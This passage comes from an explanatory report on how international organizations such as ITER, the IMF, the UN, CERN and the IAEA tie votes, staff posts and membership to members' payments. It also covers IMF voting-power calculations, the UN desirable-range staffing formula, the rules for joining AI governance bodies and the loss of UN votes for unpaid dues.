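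For other matters, including the annual budget and senior appointments, the members must first try to reach consensus. If they can't, they vote, with weights that "reflect their contributions". Decisions on safety, licensing and environmental protection also need Europe's agreement, because the reactor is in Europe and must comply with French law.

The treaty leaves the exact weights and the threshold to the Council's rules of procedure. The threshold could make an enormous difference. Suppose the weights follow the construction shares, so that Europe has five votes and the other six members have one each:

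| Votes needed, out of 11 | Europe's share of power | Share of each other member |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (simple majority) | 83.8% | 2.7% |
| 8 (two-thirds) | 41.2% | 9.8% |

With a simple majority, Europe would need only one of the other six members to vote with it to win. With a two-thirds majority, it would need three. The two-thirds rule would bring each member's power fairly close to its share of the cost, 45.5 percent for Europe and 9.1 percent for each of the others.

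The unanimity rule protects members from having to pay for a larger project than they agreed to. It also lets any one of the seven hold up a new budget when costs rise, as ITER's have repeatedly. A member short of money at home could use this power to bargain over something else.

### The IMF's quotas and the American veto

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that can't meet their foreign payments. Each of its 191 members has a quota, which determines how much it pays in, how many votes it has and how much it can normally borrow. This ties votes to payment more closely than at CERN or ITER.

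The IMF uses a formula with four ingredients as a guide to what each quota should be:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each input to the formula is the country's share of the world total. GDP is a three-year average, weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at exchange rates adjusted for price differences, according to Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. Openness is the money that flows in and out of the country for trade, income and transfers. Variability measures how much its foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, as a sign of how badly it might need a loan. Reserves are its holdings of foreign currency and gold.

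A country with 4 percent of world GDP, 3 percent of openness, 2 percent of variability and 6 percent of reserves would score 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3, or 3.5 percent. The exponent then narrows the gaps between countries slightly, so a country whose score is 1,000 times another's gets a calculated share about 708 times as large. A final adjustment makes the shares add up to 100 percent.

Small members get more help from basic votes. The IMF divides about 5.5 percent of all votes equally, which gives each member just under 0.03 percent before its quota counts. In 2016 the American quota was 83 billion special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account), about 33,000 times Tuvalu's 2.5 million. But the United States has only about 560 times as many votes as Tuvalu.

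The Atlantic Council explains that members negotiate their actual quota shares separately from the formula, and that the current shares still date from a review that ended in 2010. China has 6.08 percent of the votes, although it accounts for more than 18 percent of world income in the UN's figures.

Changing the quotas requires 85 percent of the votes. The United States has 16.49 percent, so it can block a change by itself. No other country can, but Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy could together, with 16.39 percent.

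The United States can use this veto to block changes that would end it. Boston University calculates that if every quota strictly followed the present formula, American voting power would fall to 13.99 percent and the veto would disappear. But members can't realign the quotas this way without American consent. Changing the formula also requires 85 percent of the vote (Boston University, 2025).

The veto can also delay changes that leave every member's share the same. In 2023 the members approved one such change, a general increase in quotas. It still needed approval from the US Congress in April 2026, when the IMF's head was optimistic about getting it (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*). In October the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the administration was still working to secure that approval (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF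 role against 'distortionary policies'*).

Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index for every member at thresholds between 50 and 87 percent. These are some of the results:

| Percent of the total | United States | Japan | China | Germany | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 16.49 | 6.14 | 6.08 | 5.31 | 2.63 | 2.22 |
| Power at a 50% threshold | 23.26 | 5.54 | 5.49 | 4.84 | 2.43 | 2.05 |
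| Power at an 85% threshold | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.73 | 2.59 |

For ordinary decisions, which need half the votes, the United States has much more power than its 16 percent share of the votes. The other votes are spread over 190 countries and partly cancel out, so the American votes often decide the outcome.

The last row puts the United States level with Germany, even though only the United States has a veto. At 85 percent, nearly every winning group only just reaches the threshold, so losing Germany would defeat almost any of them. The index measures how power is divided among the members, so it doesn't show that the members as a whole have become much less able to act. It also combines the power to stop a decision with the power to get one through. The high threshold makes the United States very strong at stopping decisions but no stronger than several other members at getting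 them through.

Petróczy found that a threshold of 58 to 60 percent would bring members' shares of power closest to their shares of votes. At 58 percent, the American share of power would be 16.94 percent. But only about 26 percent of all possible combinations of members could pass a proposal, compared with about half under a simple majority.

A large shareholder can also get results without a vote. In April 2025 Bessent accused the IMF of spending too much effort on climate, gender and social issues. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* reports that the IMF then scaled back its work on several of these subjects and later folded its climate and gender units into a larger department. Some members reportedly felt pressure not to raise climate issues. These changes are good evidence of American influence because they matched a specific earlier demand,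 but they are weaker evidence that the influence came from voting power. The United States was leaving other institutions at the time, and the IMF had reason to fear that it would leave the IMF too.

### Weighted votes and where the money goes

If votes bring influence, institutions with weighted votes should favor countries friendly to their largest members more than institutions with equal votes do. Druschke and Nievas (2026) tested this in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, a World Inequality Lab paper, using data on contributions, votes and spending for more than 60 organizations from 1920 to 2024. They collected much of the data from old annual reports that nobody had digitized.

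One analysis sorted countries by income per head into five groups with equal populations. Relative to GDP, 1 percent of the IMF's votes costs the poorest group about 26 times as much as the richest. The richest group holds close to 70 percent of the votes.

The 26-fold gap is less surprising given that a vote costs every country the same number of dollars, which is a larger share of a smaller economy. It matters more that poorer countries have paid in more capital relative to their GDP than richer ones. At the UN, where votes are equal, richer countries now pay a larger share of their GDP than poorer ones. However, a poor country's large IMF quota also gives it the right to borrow, which its UN dues don't.

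The researchers then looked at who received the money. They measured a country's closeness to the G7, the group of seven large, rich democracies, by its defense alliances, trade and investment treaties, and smaller cooperation agreements on matters such as research or student exchanges. Between 2010 and 2023, the quarter of developing countries with the most recent cooperation agreements received 67 percent of IMF lending. These countries had 6 percent of the developing world's population and 3 percent of its GDP. Leaving out China and India raises those shares to 12 and 7 percent, still well below their share of lending.

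Druschke and Nievas found that countries with a G7 defense alliance received about 80 percent more from the World Bank's main lending arm than other countries did, and about 177 percent more from the IMF, after allowing for population, GDP and the year. For UN spending, they tested closeness to the five permanent members of the Security Council instead and found no link.

Allies may differ from other countries in ways that affect lending, and a government that expects a loan may seek closer ties first. To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers compared elections. When voters removed a government that had been close to the G7, lending from the World Bank's main arm fell by about a third relative to what happened after other changes of government. The estimate for the IMF was too imprecise to support a conclusion, probably because the IMF lends mostly in crises. The researchers describe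 their results as evidence of a consistent pattern, not strict proof of cause.

Two of their results make the case against weighted voting less clear. The first is that the main estimates showed no favoritism toward G7 allies at the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that serves the poorest countries, even though its votes are also weighted by contributions. The association distributes most of its money by a formula based on population, income and performance, so a fixed spending rule may protect an institution from its large payers even when the voting rule doesn't.

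When Druschke and Nievas compared each country with its own past instead of with other countries, countries did receive more UN money when they had closer ties to the Security Council's permanent members. One extra cooperation agreement was associated with about 2.6 percent more money from the UN, compared with 1.5 percent more from the World Bank's main arm. They regard this comparison as answering a different question, and it does, but it still weakens the contrast between the UN and institutions with weighted votes. Donors also earmark much of the UN's money, so the equal votes in its assemblies never determined where that part went.

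The paper also offers a simple model with one rich member and one poor one. If an institution costs G in total, a country's economy is Y and votes match contributions, then:

cost of votes relative to GDP = share of votes × G ÷ Y

For an institution that costs $100 billion, 1 percent of the votes costs $1 billion. That is 0.01 percent of GDP for a $10 trillion economy and 1 percent for a $100 billion economy. In the model, reform is also hard when votes depend on payment, because cutting the poor member's bill takes away some of its votes and makes it less able to defend the cut later. With equal votes, the members can change how much each pays without affecting voting power.

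In the model, the rich member's influence over spending grows smoothly with its share of the votes. In the paper's worked example, a member with 70 percent of the votes gets a result 70 percent of the way toward what it wants. In an actual majority vote between two members, 70 percent would give it everything it wants. The model therefore describes bargaining, in which votes give a member more leverage, better than it describes voting.

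### The dispute over votes for large payers

The main argument for giving large payers more votes is accountability, because a government that pays almost nothing toward a budget has little reason to keep it down. If the UN General Assembly added $100 million to the regular budget, a country on the minimum rate would pay an extra $1,000 and the United States an extra $22 million. In *The U.S. Must Increase Diplomatic Pressure to Change the United Nations Scale*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Schaefer (2019) calculated that the 129 smallest payers could pass a UN budget while contributing 1.633 percent of it. Schaefer proposed a double majority, which would require approval from two-thirds of the members and from members that together pay two-thirds of the budget.

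The incentive exists, but the 129 countries almost never use their majority, because the Assembly has decided budgets by consensus since the 1980s. The proposal would also help more than one large payer. On the present scale, the United States and China together pay 42 percent, enough to block any budget under the proposal. In 2019, China and the developing-country group known as the G77 together paid 25.5 percent, too little to block one. China's share has since risen by eight percentage points. If the others' shares had stayed the same, China and the G77 would now pay just over a third, enough to block a budget.

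Large payers may also refuse to join, or may give less, if others can outvote them. Petróczy describes a study by Blomberg and Broz that models the IMF as a kind of insurance that rich countries finance for poor ones. In the model, rich countries are willing to pay in more when votes depend on contributions. American behavior partly fits this. The second Trump administration left 66 international bodies, GZERO Media reports, but stayed in the IMF. The IMF is also useful to Washington in other ways, such as supporting friendly governments in a crisis, so its veto there isn't the only reason to stay. But Druschke and Nievas point out that rich countries have stayed in the UN for decades without weighted votes.

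The United States has stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. Forethought attributes this to the lack of weighted voting, which is probably too simple. The United States signed the 1994 agreement that gave major investors and consumers of minerals more protection in the Authority's Council, but the Senate never ratified it.

The case for equal votes starts from the fact that a treaty legally binds a state because the state agreed to it. Small states may not agree to join a body in which a few rich ones can decide everything. Forethought's survey of research lists disadvantages of weighted voting, including weaker compliance and a higher risk that powerful members will exploit the others. The G-24, a group of developing countries, has said that their underrepresentation at the IMF "undermine[s] the organization's legitimacy and credibility", as the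 2025 Boston University report notes.

Druschke and Nievas compare institutions that weight votes with the old Swedish system in which richer taxpayers had more votes. Democracies have since dropped such rules. The comparison is imperfect because states aren't people. One vote per state gives a citizen of Tuvalu vastly more weight than a citizen of India. Allocating votes by population would be closer to national democracy, but, as the researchers acknowledge, China and India together would then have more than a third of the votes.

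China's economy would justify a much larger IMF quota, which would bring the IMF more money. The members with the most votes have been slow to allow the increase because it would give China more votes and leave them with fewer. This weakens the argument for weighting votes so that those who pay decide, since members who gained votes through past payments can use them to block new money. An institution could reduce the problem by recalculating votes automatically, as CERN does with the contributions behind its financial tests.

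A double majority partly addresses both sides' complaints, because small members can't spend the large payers' money unless some large payers agree, and large payers can't run the institution alone. Petróczy reviews work by researchers who have recommended one for the IMF. But both sides can block decisions, so the rule suits members who want broadly the same thing, as CERN's mostly do, better than it suits rivals. Requiring a minimum number of members to block a decision can reduce this problem. The Council of the European Union, which needs 55 percent of states with 65 percent of the population to pass most laws, also requires at least four states for a blocking minority. With a similar clause, Germany and Italy could no longer block a budget recommendation at CERN by themselves.

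## Filling staff and leadership posts

A government without the votes to block a budget may still hope to have its nationals working in the secretariat, which drafts most of the proposals that members vote on. The UN formally links some of its jobs to payment. It calculates a "desirable range" for each member, which is the number of professional posts it considers fair for that country's nationals. More than half of the calculation depends on what the member pays.

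### The desirable range step by step

The ranges apply to the UN Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General. The calculation starts from a base number of posts, which was 3,500 in United Nations' *Overview of human resources management reforms* (2014). The formula divides them in three ways:

- It shares 40 percent equally, which gives each of the 193 members 7.25 posts.
- It allocates 55 percent by contributions to the regular budget, or 19.25 posts for each 1 percent of the budget that a member pays.
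- It allocates the last 5 percent, or 175 posts, by population.

midpoint = 7.25 + (19.25 × percentage of the budget) + (175 × share of members' total population)

The range runs from 15 percent below the midpoint to 15 percent above it. This margin would be too narrow to be useful for small countries, so the range extends at least 4.8 posts on each side of the midpoint, and its upper limit is at least 14 posts.

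| Country | Equal part | Contribution part | Population part | Midpoint | Range | Staff, June 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.25 | 423.50 | 7.83 | 438.58 | 373–504 | 355 |
| Japan | 7.25 | 208.54 | 3.08 | 218.87 | 186–252 | 83 |
| China | 7.25 | 99.10 | 34.03 | 140.38 | 119–161 | 71 |
| United Kingdom | 7.25 | 99.70 | 1.54 | 108.49 | 92–125 | 141 |
| Kenya | 7.25 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 8.61 | 4–14 | 35 |
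| Tuvalu | 7.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 7.27 | 2–14 | 0 |

Countries that pay more get a higher range of posts, but fewer posts per dollar. The United States paid 22 percent of the budget, and the midpoint of its range was 12.5 percent of the posts. Tuvalu paid 0.001 percent, and the midpoint of its range was 0.2 percent.

Until 1962, contributions were the only factor. The General Assembly then added the other two, and the weights have stayed the same since 1988 despite repeated attempts to change them. The United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018) lists reviews going back to 1991, including a working group that could not agree on any conclusions. One option in 2018 would have moved 15 percentage points from contributions to the part shared equally among members. With that year's base of 3,600 posts, this would have cut the American midpoint by about 116 posts and given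 most small members fewer than three more each. Another option would have given half the weight of contributions to countries that supply troops and police.

A range is a guideline for recruiters, and the UN does not reserve posts for any country. Under the UN Charter, the main consideration in hiring is "efficiency, competence, and integrity", and geography comes second.

### Posts outside the formula

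Since January 2024 the system has covered all professional and higher posts paid from the regular budget, except language posts such as translator. This change raised the number of covered posts from 3,813 to 5,127. But at the end of 2024, only 3,914 of the UN Secretariat's 35,231 staff, or 11 percent, counted toward their country's range.

The formula excludes support staff and anyone paid from the separate peacekeeping budget or from voluntary contributions. The United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), a report by the Assembly's budget advisers, counted 6,979 staff in voluntarily funded jobs at the end of 2023. A donor that pays for a project therefore creates jobs outside the formula.

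WHO once included posts funded by voluntary contributions when calculating each country's staffing range. Its *Representation of developing countries in the Secretariat* (2002) explains that it used the UN's weights but counted 550 of these posts alongside 1,030 from the regular budget. This was inconsistent, because the contribution part of the formula reflected only compulsory payments. The Director-General considered adding voluntary payments to the formula, which would have let donors raise their own countries' ranges. He or she rejected the idea because it would place "inordinate importance on voluntary contributions", and the report recommended leaving out the 550 posts instead.

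The UN formula also ignores rank. A junior officer counts as much as a director, so a country can be underrepresented overall and still hold several of the most powerful posts. Reports in 2005 and 2010 proposed ranges weighted by salary, but the Assembly never adopted them.

### What the largest payers get

The three largest payers were all well below their ranges in late 2024, according to the United Nations figures:

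| Country | Desirable range | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 543–734 | 435 |
| China | 413–558 | 152 |
| Japan | 204–276 | 84 |
| Saudi Arabia | 36–54 | 5 |
| Italy | 87–117 | 161 |
| Spain | 61–83 | 111 |
| Kenya | 5–22 | 88 |

The United States, China and Japan together paid 45 percent of the regular budget that year, and their nationals held 17 percent of these posts. Kenya pays very little, but Kenyans held more of the posts than Japanese nationals did.

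This is good evidence against the idea that countries simply buy posts, especially since the governments concerned want more of them. Japan set a target of 1,000 nationals across all UN agencies by 2025. Jiji Press' *Number of Japanese Workers at U.N. Agencies Hits Record* put the total at 979 at the end of 2024, only 2 percent of all agency staff, and reported that the government hoped to gain influence by having more Japanese in leadership positions. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *The number of Japanese staff members in United Nations–related Agencies* counted 94 of them as directors or above. Lynch's *China ramps up push for more UN jobs* (2025) reported that China is also pressing for more jobs.

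The size of a shortfall depends partly on which posts the UN counts. The Secretary-General's October 2025 report on the Secretariat's composition shows the American shortfall rising from 26 to 113 during 2024 and China's from 171 to 258, mainly because the UN counted more posts, which raised every big payer's range. China's range should have risen again in January 2025, when its share of the budget went from 15 to 20 percent. With 5,100 posts counted, that adds about 133 to the midpoint of its range. The 2026 budget removed almost 19 percent of staff posts, as IISD reported, which pushes ranges back down.

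Shortfalls also take a long time to close. The UN hired only 104 people from outside for these posts in 2024, partly because it lacked cash. China, Japan and the United States were 493 people short between them, so closing the gap at that rate would take nearly five years even if the UN hired nobody from any other country.

In practice the ranges restrict hiring only loosely. Of the 104 recruits, 35 came from countries with too few staff or none, and 28 from countries that already had too many. The Assembly has asked how well senior managers are meeting their geographical targets, but its budget advisers complained in February 2026 that they still had no answer, according to UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026).

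Applicants from under-represented countries had the highest success rate of any group at the UN. If recruiters favored them because of the staffing ranges, payment helped indirectly, since a country that pays more has a higher range and is more likely to fall below it. These applicants may also have been stronger. ICAO data show no such advantage. Countries with no staff or too few supplied about 30 percent of applicants for its geographical posts over three years and about 30 percent of outside appointments. Both organizations received few applications from the countries where they most needed to recruit.

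By the end of 2025, 65 percent of UN members had staff numbers within their ranges, 12 percent were above, 13 percent were below, and 10 percent had nobody in a post that counted toward the range, according to UN-Habitat's *Recruitment, equitable geographical distribution and gender parity* (2026).

### Payment compared with wealth, language and location

The 2014 figures make it possible to compare countries that paid almost the same amount:

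| Country | Share of budget (%) | Desirable range | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.18 | 92–125 | 141 |
| China | 5.15 | 119–161 | 71 |
| Canada | 2.98 | 56–75 | 89 |
| Spain | 2.97 | 56–75 | 66 |
| Brazil | 2.93 | 58–79 | 38 |

Britain had twice as many staff as China, and Canada had more than twice as many as Brazil. Payment can't explain either difference. Language is probably part of the reason, because the Secretariat works mainly in English and French. Britain, Canada, France and Ireland were all above their ranges. But Italy was also above its range, and the United States was below its range.

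An office's location seems to matter a good deal in who gets hired. Eight countries host the Secretariat's headquarters, one of its other main offices or a regional commission. Five of them (Austria, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Lebanon) were above their ranges in 2014, compared with 15 of the other 185 members. People who live near an office can more easily take temporary work there, which can lead to a permanent job. WHO found that 25 to 30 percent of its appointments went to people already working for it as temporary staff.

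National wealth alone doesn't ensure that a country's nationals hold posts. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had nobody in these posts in 2014, although the minimums of their target ranges were 8, 7 and 14 people. Well-paid jobs at home may be one reason. The effect of education is harder to separate from those of wealth and contributions, because rich countries tend to have more graduates and also contribute more.

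Between 2014 and 2024, China's share of the budget tripled from 5.1 to 15.3 percent, while its share of the staff in these posts rose only from 2.4 to 3.9 percent. Japan's share of the budget fell from 10.8 to 8.0 percent, and its share of the staff fell from 2.9 to 2.2 percent. In both cases the staff share moved in the same direction as the budget share, as one would expect if payment had a weak and slow effect. However, China also had many more graduates and diplomats by 2024, and the UN had changed which posts it counted.

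Payment may have a different influence on senior appointments than on other posts. Novosad and Werker (2019), in *Who Runs the International System?*, examined the nationality of the most senior officials in the UN Secretariat over 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most over-represented. Democracy, spending on diplomacy, and economic and military power all predicted that a country would hold more senior posts, even after allowing for differences in competence and integrity between countries. But across the wider set of posts covered by the 2014 ranges, Norway was below its range and the other Nordic countries were within theirs. The Nordic advantage therefore seems to be largely in senior jobs, where governments lobby hardest.

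The study reports correlations, and it can't fully separate a country's economic power from what it pays because the two are closely tied. But a country's total UN dues can hardly explain why small countries do so well. *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats* (Parízek and Stephen, 2021) found that staff across the UN system became more representative between 1997 and 2015, which would be surprising if the biggest payers were taking a growing share of the jobs.

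The World Bank has always had an American president and the IMF a European managing director. Large payers have kept these posts by custom, but they also have the most votes in both institutions, so it is hard to say how much the custom depends on money.

### Staff whom governments pay

Secondment lets an institution quickly bring in an expert whose salary it might not be able to afford. The lending government can place one of its nationals in the institution without winning an open competition or waiting for a vacancy.

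Secondments bypass the desirable ranges because the ranges count only people who hold certain regular-budget posts. A government could be far above its range and still lend more staff. Poor countries can rarely afford to do the same. When governments lent the UN's peacekeeping department many military officers at their own expense in the 1990s, developing countries objected, and in 1997 the General Assembly restricted such loans mainly to urgent, temporary needs and expertise that the UN lacked.

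The scale of the practice today is hard to judge. The United Nations reported 6,166 "gratis personnel", people who work for the Secretariat without being on its payroll, in 2022 and 2023. But the category includes interns, so the total is a poor measure of how many officials governments had lent.

Governments can also pay for young people, usually their own citizens, to start UN careers. Under Junior Professional Officer schemes, a government covers the cost of employing someone for a few years. The person must then compete for a regular post, but has experience and contacts that an outsider lacks. This is probably the clearest case of money helping a country's nationals into jobs, although the government directly pays only for the temporary post.

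A seconded official who expects to return home has reason to care what the home ministry thinks, so the ministry may have influence without giving instructions. Similar doubts arise when people move between companies and the bodies that check them. An institution can reduce the risk by keeping seconded staff away from decisions about their own country. It can also pay their salaries itself, but it then loses much of the saving from using seconded staff.

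### The ITER site bargain

ITER's members negotiated over posts openly, as part of a deal about where to build the reactor. By December 2003 the talks had reached a stand-off between Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. The members chose Cadarache in June 2005, after Europe and Japan had agreed what the loser would get. European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the conclusion, by the Commission* (2006) sets out the terms:

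- Europe would support a Japanese candidate for Director-General.
- Japan could have a larger share of the staff than its 10 percent contribution implied.
- Japanese suppliers would take over some of the components that Europe had promised to provide, worth about 10 percent of construction costs.
- Europe and Japan would each put €339 million into joint fusion research in Japan.

Japan got the leadership post. ITER's first two Directors-General were Japanese, and they led the project until 2015.

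The five other members outside Europe were to pay the same share as Japan, but none of them received this promise about staff. Japan's advantage therefore came from having a rival site to give up, not from its contribution to ITER. Europe did use money to settle the dispute, but it was paying to host the reactor, and it gave up posts as part of the deal.

Europe could not choose the Director-General alone, because the appointment required unanimity. Other senior appointments could go to a vote. The draft rules of 2006 gave Europe three of the nine votes during construction and required six to pass a decision. Although Europe was paying for nearly half the reactor, it needed the support of at least three other members, and the other six could outvote it if they all agreed.

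Reserving the top job for one nationality reduces the choice of candidates. ITER's early leadership was weak, but the project had so many other problems that the site bargain's restriction on the Director-General's nationality may have made no difference.

ITER also planned to rely heavily on secondments under its draft staff rules. The organization expected to employ only about half of its staff directly, and members could pay part of their bill by lending it their own employees. The draft reserved some jobs for direct employees where French regulation favored continuity.

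### Rules meant to protect independence

The UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them. WHO's rules require it to choose staff by competition "so far as is practicable", but give existing staff preference over outsiders. WHO's Director-General can serve at most two five-year terms.

Each of these rules has a weakness. Banning officials from taking instructions from governments does little about those who already share their government's views. Competition for posts is less open when governments pay for their nationals to gain experience, or when they agree on a candidate in advance. Under a two-term limit, leaders who want a second term must still seek re-election, and even in that second term they may want to please governments if they hope for another international job.

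Secure employment should also help, because staff who can't easily lose their jobs are freer to annoy a powerful member. Only about a quarter of the UN Secretariat's staff had permanent or continuing contracts at the end of 2023, while two-thirds were on fixed terms. A staff representative told the Assembly's budget committee in February 2026 that nearly 3,000 posts had gone in a year and that a "precarious workforce" could not fully meet its responsibilities. The argument is reasonable, even though the staff unions have an obvious interest in job security.

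Some evidence suggests that officials' nationality affects their decisions even when they have promised to be independent. *Towards the Greater Good?* (Gehring and Schneider, 2018) compared countries' shares of European Union money when one of their nationals was commissioner for agriculture and when none was. These commissioners controlled the largest part of the EU's budget and were not allowed to take instructions from governments. Holding the post raised a country's share of the whole budget by about one percentage point, or €850 million a year. Commissioners are politicians nominated by their governments, so the effect may be smaller among career staff. The results also don't show whether governments applied pressure or the commissioners understood their own country's farmers best.

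Contributors can also threaten to withhold money to influence who holds leadership posts. In 2002 the United States, the largest contributor to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, demanded the removal of its Director-General, José Bustani, and threatened to withhold its dues. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstaining. Money was probably not the only pressure, because Washington had many other ways to persuade governments before the vote. An international labor tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded Bustani damages, but by then the organization had a new head.

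## Admitting members and dealing with non-payment and withdrawal

When an institution admits a new member, it changes both who shares the bill and who votes on it. Suppose ten countries each pay $10 million a year and have one vote each, and they admit ten smaller countries that pay $1 million each. The original members provide 91 percent of the money but have only half the votes. If a budget needs a two-thirds majority, the newcomers can pass one with the support of four original members. Rich countries that foresee this can ask for a different voting rule or be selective about whom they admit.

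### Open and restricted membership

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the entry rules of 15 AI governance instruments and institutions. They also scored what each one emphasizes. The score is positive if the founding text stresses development, national sovereignty and openness more than rights and safety, and negative if it does the reverse.

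| Who can join | Cases | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any state | WAICO, China's 2023 AI governance initiative, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the UN's AI dialogue and panel | 0 to +2 |
| States with shared values | Global Partnership on AI, network of AI safety institutes, G7 Hiroshima process, Council of Europe convention | −1.5 to −1 |
| States in one region | EU AI Act, African Union strategy, ASEAN guide | −2 to +1.5 |
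| A club of states | Bletchley summit, Seoul summit, BRICS statement | −1 to +2 |
| States with enough technical ability | OECD AI principles | −1 |

All four cases that select members by shared values lean toward rights and safety, and none of the four open ones does. But the groups are small, and two of the open cases are Chinese proposals, one of which grew out of the other. Some of the sorting is also debatable, because the EU AI Act binds countries because they belong to the EU, and the OECD expects its members to be democracies as well as technically capable. The pattern probably reflects what the founders wanted, since governments that care most about rights would both write them into the text and look for partners who agree.

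In June 2026, Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for how much of its organisation was in place, and noted that nobody had settled who would pay or make decisions. WAICO's founders signed an agreement a month later that sets rules on both, so the score is out of date.

Any state may apply to join WAICO, but Magliveras explains that the Council must approve each application and that the agreement sets no criteria. Existing members can therefore reject a country without citing any grounds in the agreement. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Many countries will not apply, and Magliveras expects the European Union to stay out because it has its own AI law.

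If the other large economies do not join, open entry could leave WAICO more dependent on one payer than a selective body would be. China's economy is several times larger than any other founder's. Each new small member would add a vote but little money, and if China reduced its contribution, no other member could easily make up the difference.

A government can also put a price on membership. In January 2026 the United States sent about 60 countries a draft charter for the Board of Peace, a body meant to oversee the reconstruction of Gaza. The Indian Awaaz's *US ask $ 1billion cash from countries* (2026) reports that members would serve for up to three years unless they contributed $1 billion in cash. The chairman, Donald Trump, would decide whether to renew the other members' terms. A country that paid would not need him to renew its term, and that security might be worth more to it than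 an extra vote.

### Associate members and reserved seats

CERN's ten associate members contribute money but have no vote. Together they provide 3.4 percent of all contributions. They pay an average of 4.4 million Swiss francs a year each, more than Estonia, which pays 2.1 million and has a full vote.

Under CERN's rules for its Finance Committee, an associate can send two representatives and two advisers to normal and restricted meetings, but it can't take part in formal votes. Associates preparing for full membership may join straw votes, which test opinion before a decision. The committee can meet in closed session, without associates, if its chair, the Council or a majority of the full members asks.

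Associates can still have some influence, because the committee tries to reach consensus and a good argument may persuade full members. But an associate has no vote to use if full members ignore its objection. Countries accept these terms because their scientists get access to CERN and their companies get some opportunities. The arrangement spares full members the problem in the example of the 20 countries, since associates bring money without diluting anyone's vote.

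The IAEA reserves seats on its 35-member Board of Governors for states with advanced nuclear technology. Under Article VI of its Statute, the outgoing Board names the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing nuclear raw materials. It then adds the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. This usually produces 13 reserved seats. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, elects the other 22.

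Payment is not part of this test, although most of the largest payers pass it. A reserved seat carries only one vote, but it is valuable because the holder keeps it without having to campaign for election or take turns with its neighbors. As a group, the holders also have a blocking minority. The Board needs a two-thirds majority to approve a budget, which is 24 votes if everyone takes part, so 13 members voting together could stop one.

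The Statute doesn't define "most advanced", so politics can influence who qualifies. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's reserved seat to Egypt instead of South Africa. South Africa had the more developed nuclear industry, but most governments wanted to isolate it over apartheid. A technical test for membership or seats therefore needs either a measure that everyone accepts or a body that members trust to apply it.

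### Losing a vote for not paying

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly when its arrears equal or exceed its dues for the previous two full years. A country with dues of $10 million in 2025 and $12 million in 2026 would lose its vote in January 2027 if it owed $22 million or more. It would only have to bring its debt below $22 million to regain its vote.

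The United States came close to losing its UN vote in 2026. Its regular-budget dues were about $820 million for 2025 and $759 million for 2026, or $1.58 billion for the two years. By late summer it owed $2.04 billion. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, warned in The Korea Times' *US plans $725 mil. payment towards its large UN debt* (2026) that it would probably lose its vote in January if it paid nothing more. In September it paid $725 million. That left a regular-budget debt of $1.312 billion, and a UN spokesperson said the American vote was safe for 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*. These figures simplify the test, because the UN also counts peacekeeping and tribunal dues, which increase both the debt and the threshold.

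A member can stay just below the threshold for losing its vote for as long as it likes. If it owes almost two years' dues and then pays one year's dues every year, its debt never grows. The UN puts each payment toward the oldest debt, so the payments don't have to cover the current bill. The United States can therefore keep its vote while permanently owing almost $1.6 billion, or 46 percent of the UN's regular budget for 2026, which is enough to cause a financial crisis. A country on the minimum rate can owe only about $72,000 before it loses its vote.

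The countries that lose their votes are mostly poor or in turmoil. In February 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed nine members whose arrears had reached the limit, including Afghanistan, Bolivia, Grenada and Guinea-Bissau (Report, *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Venezuela needed to pay at least $115.7 million to regain its vote.

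The penalty is also narrow. A permanent member of the Security Council that lost its Assembly vote would keep its veto. And Article 19 doesn't punish members for paying late. Members are supposed to pay within 30 days of receiving the bill, as Britain says it does, but China didn't finish paying its 2026 dues until September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) names American withholding and China's very late payments as the two main causes of the UN's cash shortage.

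The Assembly can let a member keep voting if it accepts that conditions beyond the member's control prevented payment. The member still owes the debt. The Committee on Contributions advises on requests for this exemption. São Tomé and Príncipe, a poor island state, had an exemption in 2025, while Venezuela did not.

CERN has gone further for Ukraine, an associate member, by cancelling the debt. It has waived Ukraine's contributions from the second half of 2022 to 2026. The latest waiver is worth 1,021,800 francs, according to a CERN resolution (2026). Germany's share of the shortfall is about 209,000 francs and Estonia's is about 1,700.

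Relief is easy to grant when so little money is involved. Waiving Germany's contribution would cost the other members 252 million francs. A partial reduction could still help a full member in a slump, especially because CERN's forecasting formula can set a country's contribution too high when its economy has begun to shrink, as happened with Greece for 2011.

### Withholding in the 1980s and 1990s

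Some governments can pay but refuse because they want something in return. The United States has done this repeatedly. In 1985 Congress passed the Kassebaum-Solomon amendment, which limited American payments to 20 percent of the UN's budget when the country's share was 25 percent. The limit would apply until the UN and its agencies gave members votes on budget matters in proportion to their contributions.

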